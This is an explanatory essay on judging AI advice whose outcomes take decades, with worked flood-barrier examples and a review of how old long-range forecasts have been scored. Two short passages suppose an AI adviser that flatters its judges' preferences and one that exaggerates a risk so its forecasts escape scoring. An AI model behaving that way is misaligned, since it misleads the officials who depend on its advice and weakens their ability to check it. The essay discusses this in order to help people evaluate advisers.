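# Validating AI advice whose consequences unfold over decades

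## Why advice about distant decades escapes ordinary testing

Validating an adviser means finding out how far to trust its advice before relying on it. The usual method is to compare past advice with what happened. A weather service that forecasts a 70% chance of rain for tomorrow will know by tomorrow night whether it rained, and after a year it will have 365 such comparisons to learn from. A coastal city that asks whether to raise its sea wall or move its lowest district inland will wait 20 to 50 years to learn whether the advice was good, and by then the officials who commissioned it will have retired. The time between a forecast or recommendation and its outcome is its horizon. People have begun to ask AI systems questions with horizons of decades, where this method mostly stops working.

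### Who asks AI systems for strategic advice

In June 2025, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the Cabinet, and of the boards of all federal entities and government companies, from January 2026 (The National, 2025). In September 2026 the Cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor. It consists of 32 specialised AI advisors, which assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the Cabinet and present recommendations, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The office describes safeguards for confidentiality and cybersecurity, but no procedure for comparing the impact assessments with what later happens. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, uses AI less formally, often asking ChatGPT for a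 "second opinion", as Danh (2025) reported in *AI in government?*.

Firms do the same. In a Capgemini Research Institute survey of 500 senior executives in August and September 2025, 17% actively used AI to support strategic decisions and another 42% used it selectively (*Inside the C-Suite*, 2026). The private equity firm Advent International has built an "IC Robot" ("IC" for investment committee) and trained it on 13 years of committee papers (Lichtenberg, *‘Excited and terrified’*, 2026). The robot, which has no vote, compares the assumptions in a new proposal with the results of earlier deals and flags, for example, a profit margin that no company of that type has reached before. Another investment firm, General Atlantic, has a non-voting AI member called Ada on its investment committee. Its chief executive told Axios that Ada draws on 45 years of the firm's deals and how they turned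 out (*AI "might be the biggest" tech cycle of his career*, 2025).

Investment firms can check AI advice against outcomes fairly easily. The IC Robot has real outcomes to work from because thirteen years is long enough to follow many companies from purchase to sale, though it is too short to follow one sea wall through its working life. Even at General Atlantic, the public figure measures agreement rather than outcomes. Capgemini Research Institute notes that Ada agrees with the human team 80–90% of the time, but that rate would be the same whether they were usually right together or usually wrong together.

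### Four obstacles to learning from outcomes

*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introductory essay to a special issue of *Strategy Science*, compares strategy with algorithmic trading. Once traders had a verified measure on which machines did better, competition shifted decisions to machines fairly quickly. In strategy, feedback is slower, causes are harder to identify and the goal is vaguer, so organisations need credible evidence of decision quality "before years of outcomes arrive". Waiting for those outcomes would solve only part of the problem.

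We can wait to see whether advice was right, but its errors can be repeated and acted on in the meantime. Suppose an adviser draws up a thirty-year energy plan every year and consistently underestimates how long it takes to connect new power stations to the grid. A forecaster whose predictions were scored daily would notice an error like this within weeks. The energy adviser will have issued thirty plans with the same flaw before the first one comes due, and engineers will have built much of what those plans recommended.

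Waiting reveals only the outcome of the option that was chosen. A recommendation compares options, so "raise the wall" contains at least two conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of what will happen if someone takes a stated action. One is for the city with a higher wall, and the other is for the city with its lowest district moved inland. Suppose the city raises the wall, and thirty years later the district is dry and prosperous. The advice looks good, but moving the district might have cost half as much and left everyone just as safe. No record can settle this, because it depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened under the option the city turned down. Advent gets closer to the counterfactual than most, because its papers cover deals it declined as well as deals it made, and the firm's co-chair says the IC Robot has information on what happened to both. But for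 a declined deal, the records can only show how the company fared without Advent, so its performance under Advent remains a guess.

Advice about distant decades also produces too few independent outcomes to test it well. Suppose an adviser says that water has a 1% chance of coming over the new wall in any given year. If that is right, the probability of thirty dry years in a row is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. If the true chance is 2%, the probability is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Thirty dry years are the most likely result either way, so they barely help anyone tell a correct adviser from one that understated the danger by half.

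Collecting more cases helps less than one might hope, because long-run outcomes tend to be correlated. Ten sea walls along one coast face the same storms, and forty energy plans from the same year face the same recessions and changes in the price of gas. By a standard formula, if every pair among n outcomes has a correlation of ρ, their average carries about as much information as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent outcomes. Forty plans with a modest correlation of 0.2 therefore provide about as much information as four and a half independent ones.

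The last of the four obstacles is that advice, unlike a weather forecast, can change the outcome it predicts. If an adviser gives a 60% chance that a district will flood by 2050, and the city responds by building a barrier, the district may stay dry because of the warning. A careless scorer would still count the warning as a miss. Conversely, if an adviser predicts that a town will lose half its people, and the government therefore cancels the town's new railway line, the cancellation alone may make the prediction come true. Adding a condition ("60% if the city builds nothing") fixes the wording, but the forecast still can't be scored if the city builds, because it then becomes another counterfactual.

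### The adviser changes before its record arrives

All of this applies to human advisers too. AI adds another problem, because by the time a system's advice can be checked against outcomes, newer systems will have replaced it.

Current models last little more than a year. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Opus 4.1, dated 5 August 2025, as retired on 5 August 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, dated September 2025, as retired on 30 November 2026. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5, dated 7 August 2025, on 11 December 2026. Successors can appear within weeks of each other. The release list at endoflife.date has GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, seven weeks later. If models continued to last about sixteen months each, more than twenty would come and go, one after another, over a thirty-year horizon.

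The change can also be hard to see from outside. Advent's wider AI platform uses several language models at once, so replacing any of them changes the adviser, even though its name and archive of deals stay the same.

A retired model's record is probably still some evidence about its successor. A developer's next model comes from similar methods and overlapping training text, so it may well share some of the last one's blind spots. It may equally have lost old faults and picked up new ones, which testers could check by running both models on the same questions. Retirement makes that harder, and Anthropic lists the loss of access for "ongoing and comparative studies" among its downsides. The company has committed to preserving its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. An auditor in 2056 might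 therefore be able to question the model that recommended the wall. This would help the auditor work out what went wrong, but the city council will be getting its advice from a different system by then.

### How to score a forecast

Good tools exist for evaluating advice once its outcomes are known, and most of the evidence about long-range advice uses their measures. These tools require the adviser to give a probability forecast, which puts a number such as 70% on an event that will clearly either happen or not, so they can't score a statement like "Flooding is a serious possibility."

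Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed what is now one of the most common scores. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, observed that people had argued for more than half a century about how to verify weather forecasts, largely because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. The form of the Brier score used for yes-or-no events is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

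The error is squared so that shading a forecast up or down can only worsen the expected score. If an event's true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is smallest when p equals q, and no amount of skill can remove the second.

A forecaster's score means little unless it is compared with a baseline, a simple rule that the forecaster must beat to show skill. The usual baseline is the base rate, which is how often similar events happened in comparable past cases. Suppose that 40% of past flood barriers were finished on schedule, and an adviser forecasts whether five new ones will be. The baseline forecast is a 40% chance for each barrier, using no information about the individual projects.

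| Barrier | Adviser's forecast | On schedule? | Adviser's squared gap | Baseline's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| B | 60% | No | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| C | 70% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| D | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| E | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.108 | 0.240 |

The adviser's score is 55% lower than the baseline's, which looks like real skill. It did badly on barrier B, but its results elsewhere offset this.

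The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% happen. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The baseline in the table has perfect calibration, because it gave every barrier a 40% chance and two in five were on schedule, but it has no discrimination. The adviser has perfect discrimination, because it gave both barriers that were on schedule higher probabilities than any of the late ones. If it had halved all its probabilities, their order and its discrimination would be unchanged, but its Brier score would rise to 0.177 because the probabilities would be far too low. An adviser with good discrimination and poor calibration can still rank options usefully, and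 a judge with enough past cases can correct its probabilities. The same correction can't help an adviser that gives everything 40%, because its probabilities don't distinguish one option from another.

Five forecasts are very few, though. If barrier C had slipped past its date, the adviser's score would be 0.188 and the baseline's 0.200, and nearly all of the apparent skill would be gone. Someone judging thirty-year advice may have fewer than five outcomes to work with.

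### Mistaken advice and pleasing advice

A bad score shows that an adviser was wrong but not why. Imagine two AI systems that both recommend a sea wall when the city should have moved the district. One misread the evidence about storm surges. The other learned in training that its judges give higher marks to plans they already favour, and they favour sea walls. Better surge data would correct the first system's mistake but would not stop the second from flattering its judges. If the consequences came soon, they would eventually count against both systems. But when they take decades, the judges' approval is available long before any outcome, so it is easier to train on. *Can AI Do Strategy?* raises the general form of this worry as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. Ada's 80–90% agreement with its colleagues could reflect good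 judgement or just skill at agreeing with them.

Someone judging such advice today can first write it down as claims that can later be marked right or wrong, then look at how forecasts and models from decades ago fared once their target dates arrived. They can then test the adviser on past cases and short-range questions, take early measurements that stand in for the final outcome, and run checks that don't need an outcome. Finally, they have to decide how much to risk on advice that is still unproven.

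## Writing the advice down as claims that can be checked

Advice is usually a recommendation with reasons, and nobody can judge a recommendation right or wrong until someone works out what it predicts. In an invented example, a city on an estuary asks an AI adviser how to protect its lowest district from the sea. The adviser recommends building a tidal barrier now, for 6 billion. The city could instead raise its embankments for 1 billion and decide in 15 years whether to add the barrier, which would then cost 7 billion (all in today's prices). The adviser's main reason is that it puts the chance of "a high sea-level path" at 80%. The adviser doesn't define that path, so the council could wait 50 years and still not know whether the adviser was right.

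### Breaking the recommendation into parts

The written record should start with the decision and the options the adviser rejected, including any it ruled out early, such as moving the district inland. It should then give the expected cost and chance of flooding under each option, so that a later reviewer has something to score. Official planning often omits such estimates. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) note that US military doctrine directs planners to identify the actions that maximise the chances of success, but not necessarily to identify what those chances are.

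Giving a forecast for every option also avoids self-defeating predictions. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example from Covid-19. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever a forecaster puts the chance of many infections above 50%, and distancing always works. A high forecast then leads to few infections and a low one leads to many, so no single forecast can be right. A forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it is right whatever the government does. This works as long as the forecast affects the outcome only by changing which action is taken.

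Scoring such a pair is harder. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules, including the Brier score, don't always encourage correct forecasts when the forecasts influence what happens. Suppose the true chance of a flood by 2076 is 1% with the barrier and 40% with embankments alone. An honest forecaster's expected Brier score is about 0.01 if the city builds the barrier and 0.24 if it doesn't. An adviser rewarded for low scores would gain by exaggerating the danger of the embankments, since the city would then build the barrier and nobody could score the exaggerated forecast.

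The next step is to separate forecasts, causal claims and value judgements. An estimate of how far the sea will rise is a forecast, which can be checked against later measurements. The claim that a barrier would keep the district dry is causal, so checking it also requires estimating what would have happened without the barrier. How much today's taxpayers should give up to spare people a flood in 2076 is a value judgement. Evidence can't settle it, so the council should decide it openly instead of leaving it implicit in the adviser's calculations.

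Conditional forecasts are easy to mistake for causal claims. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger dynomight discusses a proposal to make decisions by betting on what would follow from each option. If people bet on a higher Tesla share price in the event that the company fires Elon Musk, the bets show only that the two events go together, not that firing him would raise the price. A board willing to fire him might be a sign of something else about the company. Similarly, cities that build barriers may suffer worse storms than cities that don't, because cities often build after bad storms. Robin Hanson, who made the betting proposal, replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that conditioning on randomly made decisions solves the problem. A council won't make a 6 billion decision at random, but it can ask the adviser to suppose that the city commits to each option today, knowing only what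 it knows now.

Splitting advice into smaller claims may also improve the forecasts themselves. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reports that guidelines for consulting experts in health care agree on breaking quantities into simpler ones. There is some evidence from AI too. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents split each of 500 questions into three to five subquestions and research those first. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The gain is small, the margins of error overlap, and the questions came due within about three months, so this is weak evidence about forecasts for 2076. The stronger reason to split advice is that different people can then check different parts, with engineers looking at the construction cost and oceanographers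 at the sea level.

### The clairvoyance test

A claim passes the clairvoyance test if someone who knew the future could settle it without asking what it means. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) gives the example of "the price of wheat in 1980". A clairvoyant would have to ask what kind of wheat, how much, on which date, at which exchange, and whether to give the buying or the selling price. The closing price of 10,000 bushels at a named Chicago exchange on 30 June 1980 needs much less explaining. SmartOrg's textbook *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021) calls the test "surprisingly difficult to pass" and describes a clairvoyant who has no expertise and can only look things up.

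The adviser's "high sea-level path" fails this test. The clairvoyant can read a tide gauge in 2076 but doesn't know what counts as high, where to measure, or whether to include the sinking of the land. This version passes: "The average reading of the harbour tide gauge over 2071–2075 will be at least 50 centimetres above its average over 2021–2025." The gauge stands on the same sinking ground as the district, so it measures the rise that matters for flooding, and averaging over five years keeps one odd year from deciding the result. The council should then ask for the probability again, because the adviser gave its 80% for a vaguer phrase. Suppose the adviser still gives 80%.

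Probabilities need to be numbers for the same reason. When SmartOrg asked groups of executives what "unlikely" meant, one person might answer 20 to 30% and another less than 5%, and neither had realized they disagreed.

Each claim also needs a source of data that will still exist when the claim is checked. Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 questions that their AI agents had written, and three could not be settled because the data were unavailable, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped their collection. These questions had to last only about three months. The problem grows over decades, as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found when it looked at old long-range forecasts. Some were too vague to check, like a 1964 forecast of "reliable" weather forecasts, but even precise ones could be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the US population aged 14 and over in 2000,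 but the two sources found for checking it disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over. Our city should therefore name a second gauge now and set a rule for switching to it.

Careful wording won't prevent every dispute about whether a claim came true. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders, then changed some contested verdicts to see how much the scores moved. Treating India as a declared nuclear power several years earlier left the five-year Brier scores unchanged to two decimal places. Reversing the verdict on the border between China and India worsened the 25-year scores from 0.15 to 0.17.

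AI can do much of the drafting. Bosse and colleagues' agents wrote 14,073 questions, and separate agents checked them for quality, ambiguity and whether anyone could settle them. After the removal of duplicates, 1,499 remained. The researchers estimate that about 4% of these were faulty enough to need cancelling, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions. They suggest conditional questions, which advice depends on, for future work.

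### The barrier advice as a list of claims

The table shows what the city's advice might look like when written as claims that can be checked. All the probabilities except the 80% are invented answers to the council's follow-up questions.

| Claim | Kind | Adviser's figure | What settles it | Check by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harbour gauge averages at least 10 cm higher over 2036–2040 than over 2021–2025 | Forecast | 85% | Gauge records | 2041 |
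| It averages at least 50 cm higher over 2071–2075 | Forecast | 80% | Gauge records | 2076 |
| If the city builds now, the barrier is working by the end of 2036 and has cost no more than 6 billion | Conditional forecast | 60% | Audited city accounts | 2037 |
| If the city waits, the lowest valid bid for the barrier in 2041 is no more than 7 billion | Conditional forecast | 55% | Bids received | 2041 |
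| If the city only raises the embankments, the sea comes over them at least once by the end of 2041 | Conditional forecast | 14% | Port authority's flood log | 2041 |
| In a storm surge, closing the barrier keeps the water inside at least 1 metre lower than outside | Causal claim | 95% | Gauges on both sides | First surge after opening |
| By 2076, building now has left the city better off than waiting would have | Causal claim | 75% | Nothing directly, because it needs the counterfactual | Never |
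| The city should discount future costs and benefits at 1.5% a year | Value judgement | None | The council | Now |

The sea-level forecasts are especially useful because the city can score them whichever option it takes. Most of the other claims apply to only one option. Either way, the council will be able to check about three of the eight claims by 2041, which is far too few to measure the adviser's calibration but enough to expose a badly wrong cost estimate. The council will never be able to check the most important claim, that building now is better than waiting.

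The council should store the table with the exact model version, the full prompt, any documents and settings it supplied, and the adviser's complete answer and reasoning. It should also run the same prompt many times and keep every answer, because a model that gives a probability of 80% once may give 60% the next time. If the sea-level forecast turns out to be wrong, the recorded reasoning may show whether the adviser relied on a poor estimate of melting ice or made an arithmetic error, although a model's written reasoning may not include everything that influenced its answer. A dated copy held outside the city government would stop anyone from quietly improving the advice later.

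### Small yearly risks over long periods

The 14% in the table comes from a yearly risk of 1%, which sounds much less alarming. If an event has the same chance f every year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. A 1% yearly risk comes to 14% over 15 years, 39% over 50 and 63% over a century.

Tetlock and colleagues describe two common shortcuts for turning a yearly risk into a risk for the whole century. If the risk is 1% a year, adding up the years gives 100%, which is too high, and averaging them gives 1%, which is far too low. Their own forecasters had judged the chance of the same events over 5, 10 and 25 years. If the yearly risk stays constant, someone who gives 20% for five years should give 36% for ten and 67% for 25. Most of the forecasters who gave 10% or more for five years raised their later figures by less than a constant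 risk implies.

The formula assumes a constant risk, but the risk grows as the sea rises. If the yearly risk is 1% for fifty years and 2% for the next fifty, the risk over the whole century is 78%. The council should ask for both the yearly risk and the risk over the whole period. If the two don't fit the formula, the adviser has either made a mistake or assumed that the risk will change, and should explain which.

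### How a discount rate can decide the answer

Discounting converts future money into its value today by dividing it by (1 + r)ᵀ, where r is the yearly discount rate and T the number of years. One million due in 50 years is worth about 475,000 today at 1.5%, but only 87,000 at 5%. An adviser can therefore make the damage from a flood 50 years away look more than five times as large just by lowering the rate from 5% to 1.5%, and its summary may not mention the rate.

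In the city's case, the discount rate can reverse the recommendation even if the forecasts for sea level and construction costs stay the same. If the city will certainly need the barrier, and we ignore any flood damage before it is built, building now costs 6 billion, while waiting costs 1 billion now and 7 billion in 15 years. At 1.5%, the later payment is worth 5.6 billion today, so waiting costs 6.6 billion in total and building now is cheaper. At 5%, the later payment is worth only 3.4 billion, so waiting is cheaper at 4.4 billion. The two options cost the same at a rate of about 2.3%.

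The standard rate in the UK is above that point. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets it at 3.5% a year after inflation for short-term proposals. Freeman and Groom (2026), who reviewed the rate independently for the Treasury in the *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, list the four assumptions behind it:

- 0.5% for pure time preference, which means counting a benefit for less just because it comes later
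- 1% for the risk of catastrophe
- 2% for expected yearly growth in consumption per person
- a multiplier of 1 on that growth, which reflects how much less an extra pound is worth to richer people

The rate is 0.5% + 1% + (1 × 2%) = 3.5%. Growth and catastrophe are forecasting questions, but time preference is largely an ethical one. The Treasury's method uses lower rates for projects lasting more than 30 years, and for very long-term projects it also tests the result with time preference set to zero. An adviser that adopts 3.5% because it is the usual figure makes an ethical choice for the council. The council can make that choice visible by asking for the recommendation at several rates, and for the rate at which the recommendation changes.

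### What precision costs

Precise claims take work, and the work grows quickly when quantities depend on one another. Staël von Holstein and Matheson calculate that three quantities with three possible values each need three probability distributions if they are independent, but thirteen if each depends on the ones before it. They advise adding detail only while it improves the decision enough to justify the extra work.

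Precision can also draw attention to the wrong things. A tide gauge is easy to read, but residents care more about whether the district will still be a good place to live, which no instrument measures. Open Philanthropy admits that most of its forecasts are imprecise, because the factors that matter most to a grant are often nearly impossible, or far too expensive, to state precisely. If the council keeps only the claims that pass the clairvoyance test, it may judge its adviser on physical measurements and overlook what residents care about more.

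One remedy is to name a future judge. The claim becomes "In 2076, a panel will find that the district is still a good place to live", and the adviser gives that a probability. Open Philanthropy cites a Metaculus question on whether a disputed nuclear technology would produce "fairly convincing evidence" by the end of 2018. Two named people were to settle it, or a panel of three physicists if they disagreed. But the adviser must now predict how the judges will decide as well as how the district will fare, and judges may refuse or be unable to serve. Many will die over 50 years, so the city should name an office or a way of choosing the panel, and write down examples of what would and wouldn't count as a good place to live.

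Another approach is to use several partial measures, such as the number of households, the share of homes that insurers will cover against flooding, and residents' answers to a regular survey. Each can pass the clairvoyance test but still mislead by itself. For instance, the number of households might fall because a factory closed. The council should decide in advance how many of the measures must show good results for the advice to count as good. Otherwise, later councils can pick whichever measure suits them.

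Even when a claim is clearly worded, giving it a single probability can be falsely precise. Bradley, whose thesis uses flood defences as an example, argues for representing such uncertainty with a set of probabilities. The adviser might give the high sea-level path a range of 55% to 90%. That may be more honest than saying 80%, but a Brier score can only be calculated from a single number, so the council should also ask for a best single estimate and keep both.

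## What scoring the forecasts of the 1960s to the 1990s showed

The council can't wait until 2076 to check claims like these, but it can check older ones whose dates have passed. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, think tanks, governments and the United Nations published hundreds of forecasts for the years around 2000 and 2020, and several researchers have since scored them. The forecasts' overall success rates range from 3% to 89%. The forecasters' skill explains only part of that range. Much of the rest comes from which forecasts the researchers chose and how strictly they interpreted them.

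### How to score an old forecast

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) describes the work in detail. Mullins, an engineer at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, did the study for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more.

Scorers first have to extract individual forecasts from books and reports that weren't written to be scored. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and kept 761. Its rules excluded causal forecasts ("Because of X, Y will happen") because nobody can verify them. Even this large study therefore has no success rate for causal claims, which advice depends on.

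The team interpreted the forecasts' wording with a fixed dictionary, in which "several" meant 4 to 10, "significant" growth meant more than 15%, and "soon" meant within five years. They treated "will", "likely" and "probably" alike, as predictions that the event would happen, and excluded forecasts that said "may" or "could". This keeps the scoring consistent, but a miss counts as much against a forecaster who wrote "probably" as against one who wrote "will".

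The scorers then have to find out what happened. Mullins's team wanted two independent sources for each forecast but accepted a single source in 15% of cases. Checking the facts sometimes made a forecast look strange. A 1964 study predicted that armies would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942, so the researchers assumed they had misunderstood the forecast. Gavin Leech, whose consultancy Arb Research scored predictions by science fiction writers, "very often smirked at a claim" before realising that it had come true under a different name.

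A scorer also has to decide how early or late an event can be and still count as correctly forecast. Mullins allowed 30% of the forecast's horizon either way, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 could happen at any time from 1997 to 2003. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is a success under this rule, which gives a 28-year forecast about eight years' leeway. The concentration was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005, so a strict reading would count the forecast as a miss.

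Finally, the success rate needs a baseline, such as the success rate of extending existing trends in a straight line, but most of these studies don't have one.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

The best-known test concerns *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Kahn was a nuclear strategist who became a leading professional futurist. The book lists 100 technical innovations as very likely before the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel rate all 100.

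Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that eight experts independently marked each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The best-rated included cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Among the worst were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. When Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, about 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field.

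The overall figure seems fairly robust. The futurist Andy Hines, surprised that it was so low, rescored the list himself and found that 49% of the forecasts had clearly occurred. Another 25% were close, so a scorer who accepted near misses could have reported 74% for the same book.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected to do much better. They gave no probabilities, but they wrote that for each innovation "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of success by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser considers two readings. In the first, they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen, which would make them hugely overconfident. In the second, they thought 90 to 95 of the innovations each had a "great likelihood" of happening, meaning something like 65–90%, so they should have expected roughly 60 to 85 to happen, which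 is still more than did.

Muehlhauser leans towards the harsher reading because the book has a second, shorter list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener describe as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That allows probabilities of up to 83%, so everything on the main list should have been more likely than that. If they had given each of the 100 innovations 90%, their Brier score would have been about 0.45, against 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

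### Sixteen documents and 435 verified forecasts

The documents in Mullins's study include *The Year 2000*, UN projections of city populations, two NASA reports and *Limits to Growth*, a 1972 computer study. The team could check the outcomes of 435 forecasts, of which 152 (35%) succeeded. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Grouped by | Category | Verified forecasts | Success rate |
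|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Demographics | 135 | 41% |
| | Natural resources | 25 | 40% |
| | Technology | 128 | 37% |
| | Energy | 32 | 31% |
| | Environment | 24 | 29% |
| | Economy | 91 | 19% |
| Method | Extending numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
| | Extending trends qualitatively | 37 | 41% |
| | Computer and economic models | 109 | 38% |
| | Scenarios and gaming | 133 | 30% |
| | Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |
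| Horizon | 10 years | 47 | 34% |
| | 11–20 years | 128 | 33% |
| | More than 20 years | 260 | 36% |

The poor result for economic forecasts is probably real. It rests on 91 forecasts from eight documents, and the gap between economic and demographic forecasts is much larger than chance would normally produce. But the statistical test treats the forecasts as independent, and a wrong forecast of world growth would have made many others in the same document wrong too.

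The differences between methods are harder to trust. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one document, Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study for the RAND Corporation, where 11 of 61 forecasts succeeded. That low rate may reflect a weakness in asking experts, or it may be that these experts were asked about unusually difficult things. Results also varied widely within a method. Among forecasts made by extending numerical trends, 19 of 28 in NASA's *Outlook for Space* were right, compared with 2 of 10 in a UN report on agriculture.

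Longer forecasts succeeded as often as shorter ones but missed by more years, because the allowed error grows with the horizon. A ten-year forecast has to fall within a 7-year window, and a thirty-year forecast within a 19-year window. The equal success rates are therefore less reassuring for anyone judging a 50-year plan than they first appear.

Mullins concludes that every method beat an uninformed guess. The team modeled such a guess as a date picked at random from the next 36 years, for an event equally likely to happen in any of the next 59. This guess falls within the 30% window about 21% of the time on average, but by the same formula it succeeds 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at thirty. The ten-year forecasts succeeded 34% of the time, almost three times as often as guessing, while those of more than 20 years succeeded 36% of the time, not far above guessing.

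Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, doesn't find this comparison convincing. In his later survey for Open Philanthropy, he contrasts it with the psychologist Philip Tetlock's early forecasting tournaments, where each question had a fixed set of answers. If a country's borders can stay the same, expand or contract, a random guesser has a one in three chance of being right. Old books don't list the possible answers, so Mullins's team had to invent the odds for a random guess. Anyone in 1967 could have guessed better than the team's formula, which treats human hibernation and the growth of cities as equally likely to happen in any given year and assumes that both will happen eventually.

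Another weakness of the test is that the team assumed each method was at least as good as guessing and rejected this only on strong evidence. Expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time in the trimmed sample, compared with 21% for guessing, but it passed because the shortfall could have been chance. Passing the test therefore does not show that the experts did better than guessing.

The study also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. But the team could measure timing only for the 236 forecasts whose events had happened. This left out 187 others, and any of those events that still happen will come later than forecast.

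The team couldn't verify 43% of the forecasts, for lack of time or good information. The success rate would fall from 35% to 20% if all of these failed, and rise to 63% if all of them succeeded. The true rate is probably in the lower part of that range, because the quantities that governments measure well, such as population, tend to change slowly and are easier to predict, though nobody has checked this. The team also dropped 12 extreme failures from its statistical tests, which had a much smaller effect, raising the rate from 35% to 36%.

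### Why military forecasts scored 76%

Two other studies of technology forecasts reached very different conclusions about long horizons. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine possible influences on accuracy and found that only the method and the horizon mattered. Forecasts of up to ten years succeeded 38–39% of the time and longer ones only 14%. Five years later, Mullins, a co-author, used the same 30% rule and found that long-range technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time. The two studies differed mainly in the documents they used, which suggests that the choice of documents can matter more than anything the researchers set out to measure.

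Fye and colleagues also concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. The later study doesn't support this, since only 19 of its 58 expert forecasts concerned events that had happened, compared with 52 of 78 for numerical trends.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, got a much higher figure, an average score of 0.76. They took 81 statements about the weapons and equipment of 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score them. A technology counted as available if someone in any country had tested and qualified a complete system, put it on sale or begun to use it, even experimentally. The scientists could also give partial credit.

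Other scoring rules gave even higher results. If half credit or better counts as correct, 81% of the statements pass. If a statement only has to point to an area where research is active and has made progress, 89% pass.

These rules are much easier to satisfy than the 30% window, because a technology could arrive at any time up to 2020 and nobody had to be buying it in quantity. Kott and Perconti defend leaving out purchases because an army may not buy a weapon until it needs one, and they wanted to judge forecasts of technology rather than of wars. That is reasonable for a research manager, but someone judging a flood defence plan needs to know whether the barrier will be working in the harbour. A successful prototype in another country wouldn't be enough.

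Kott and Perconti also removed caveats. "It is possible, if research goes well, that X will be available" became "X will be available", which penalized careful forecasters. A more serious gap, which they admit, is that they didn't count technologies that arrived but that no one on their list had predicted. A forecaster who made three safe predictions and missed the most important weapon of the period would have scored 100%. Similarly, every claim in the council's table could come true and the plan could still fail because of something the adviser never mentioned.

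Despite these differences, the studies agree that forecasts about computing and related technologies were more accurate than others. In Kott and Perconti's study, statements about sensing, communications, cyber warfare and command averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, and Albright's 80% was for computers and communication. Albright argues that forecasters in these fields had a trend to follow, because computing power was already rising steadily in 1967 and its cost was falling.

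### What the old records can't tell us

Muehlhauser wanted to learn how accurate long-range forecasts tend to be, but ended up with a list of reasons why this is hard to find out. The first is vague wording. Anyone can check a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. But a 1964 forecast expected a central data store "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. What became the internet grew slowly, so this forecast could have come true in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

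Missing probabilities are a bigger problem for judging an adviser. A 50% success rate shows good calibration if the adviser gave every prediction a 50% chance, but severe overconfidence if they gave each one 90%. Most old forecasters gave no number, which is why the argument about Kahn and Wiener depends on how one ambiguous sentence is read. The records also don't usually show how hard the questions were, and a forecaster can get a high success rate from easy predictions, such as that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years.

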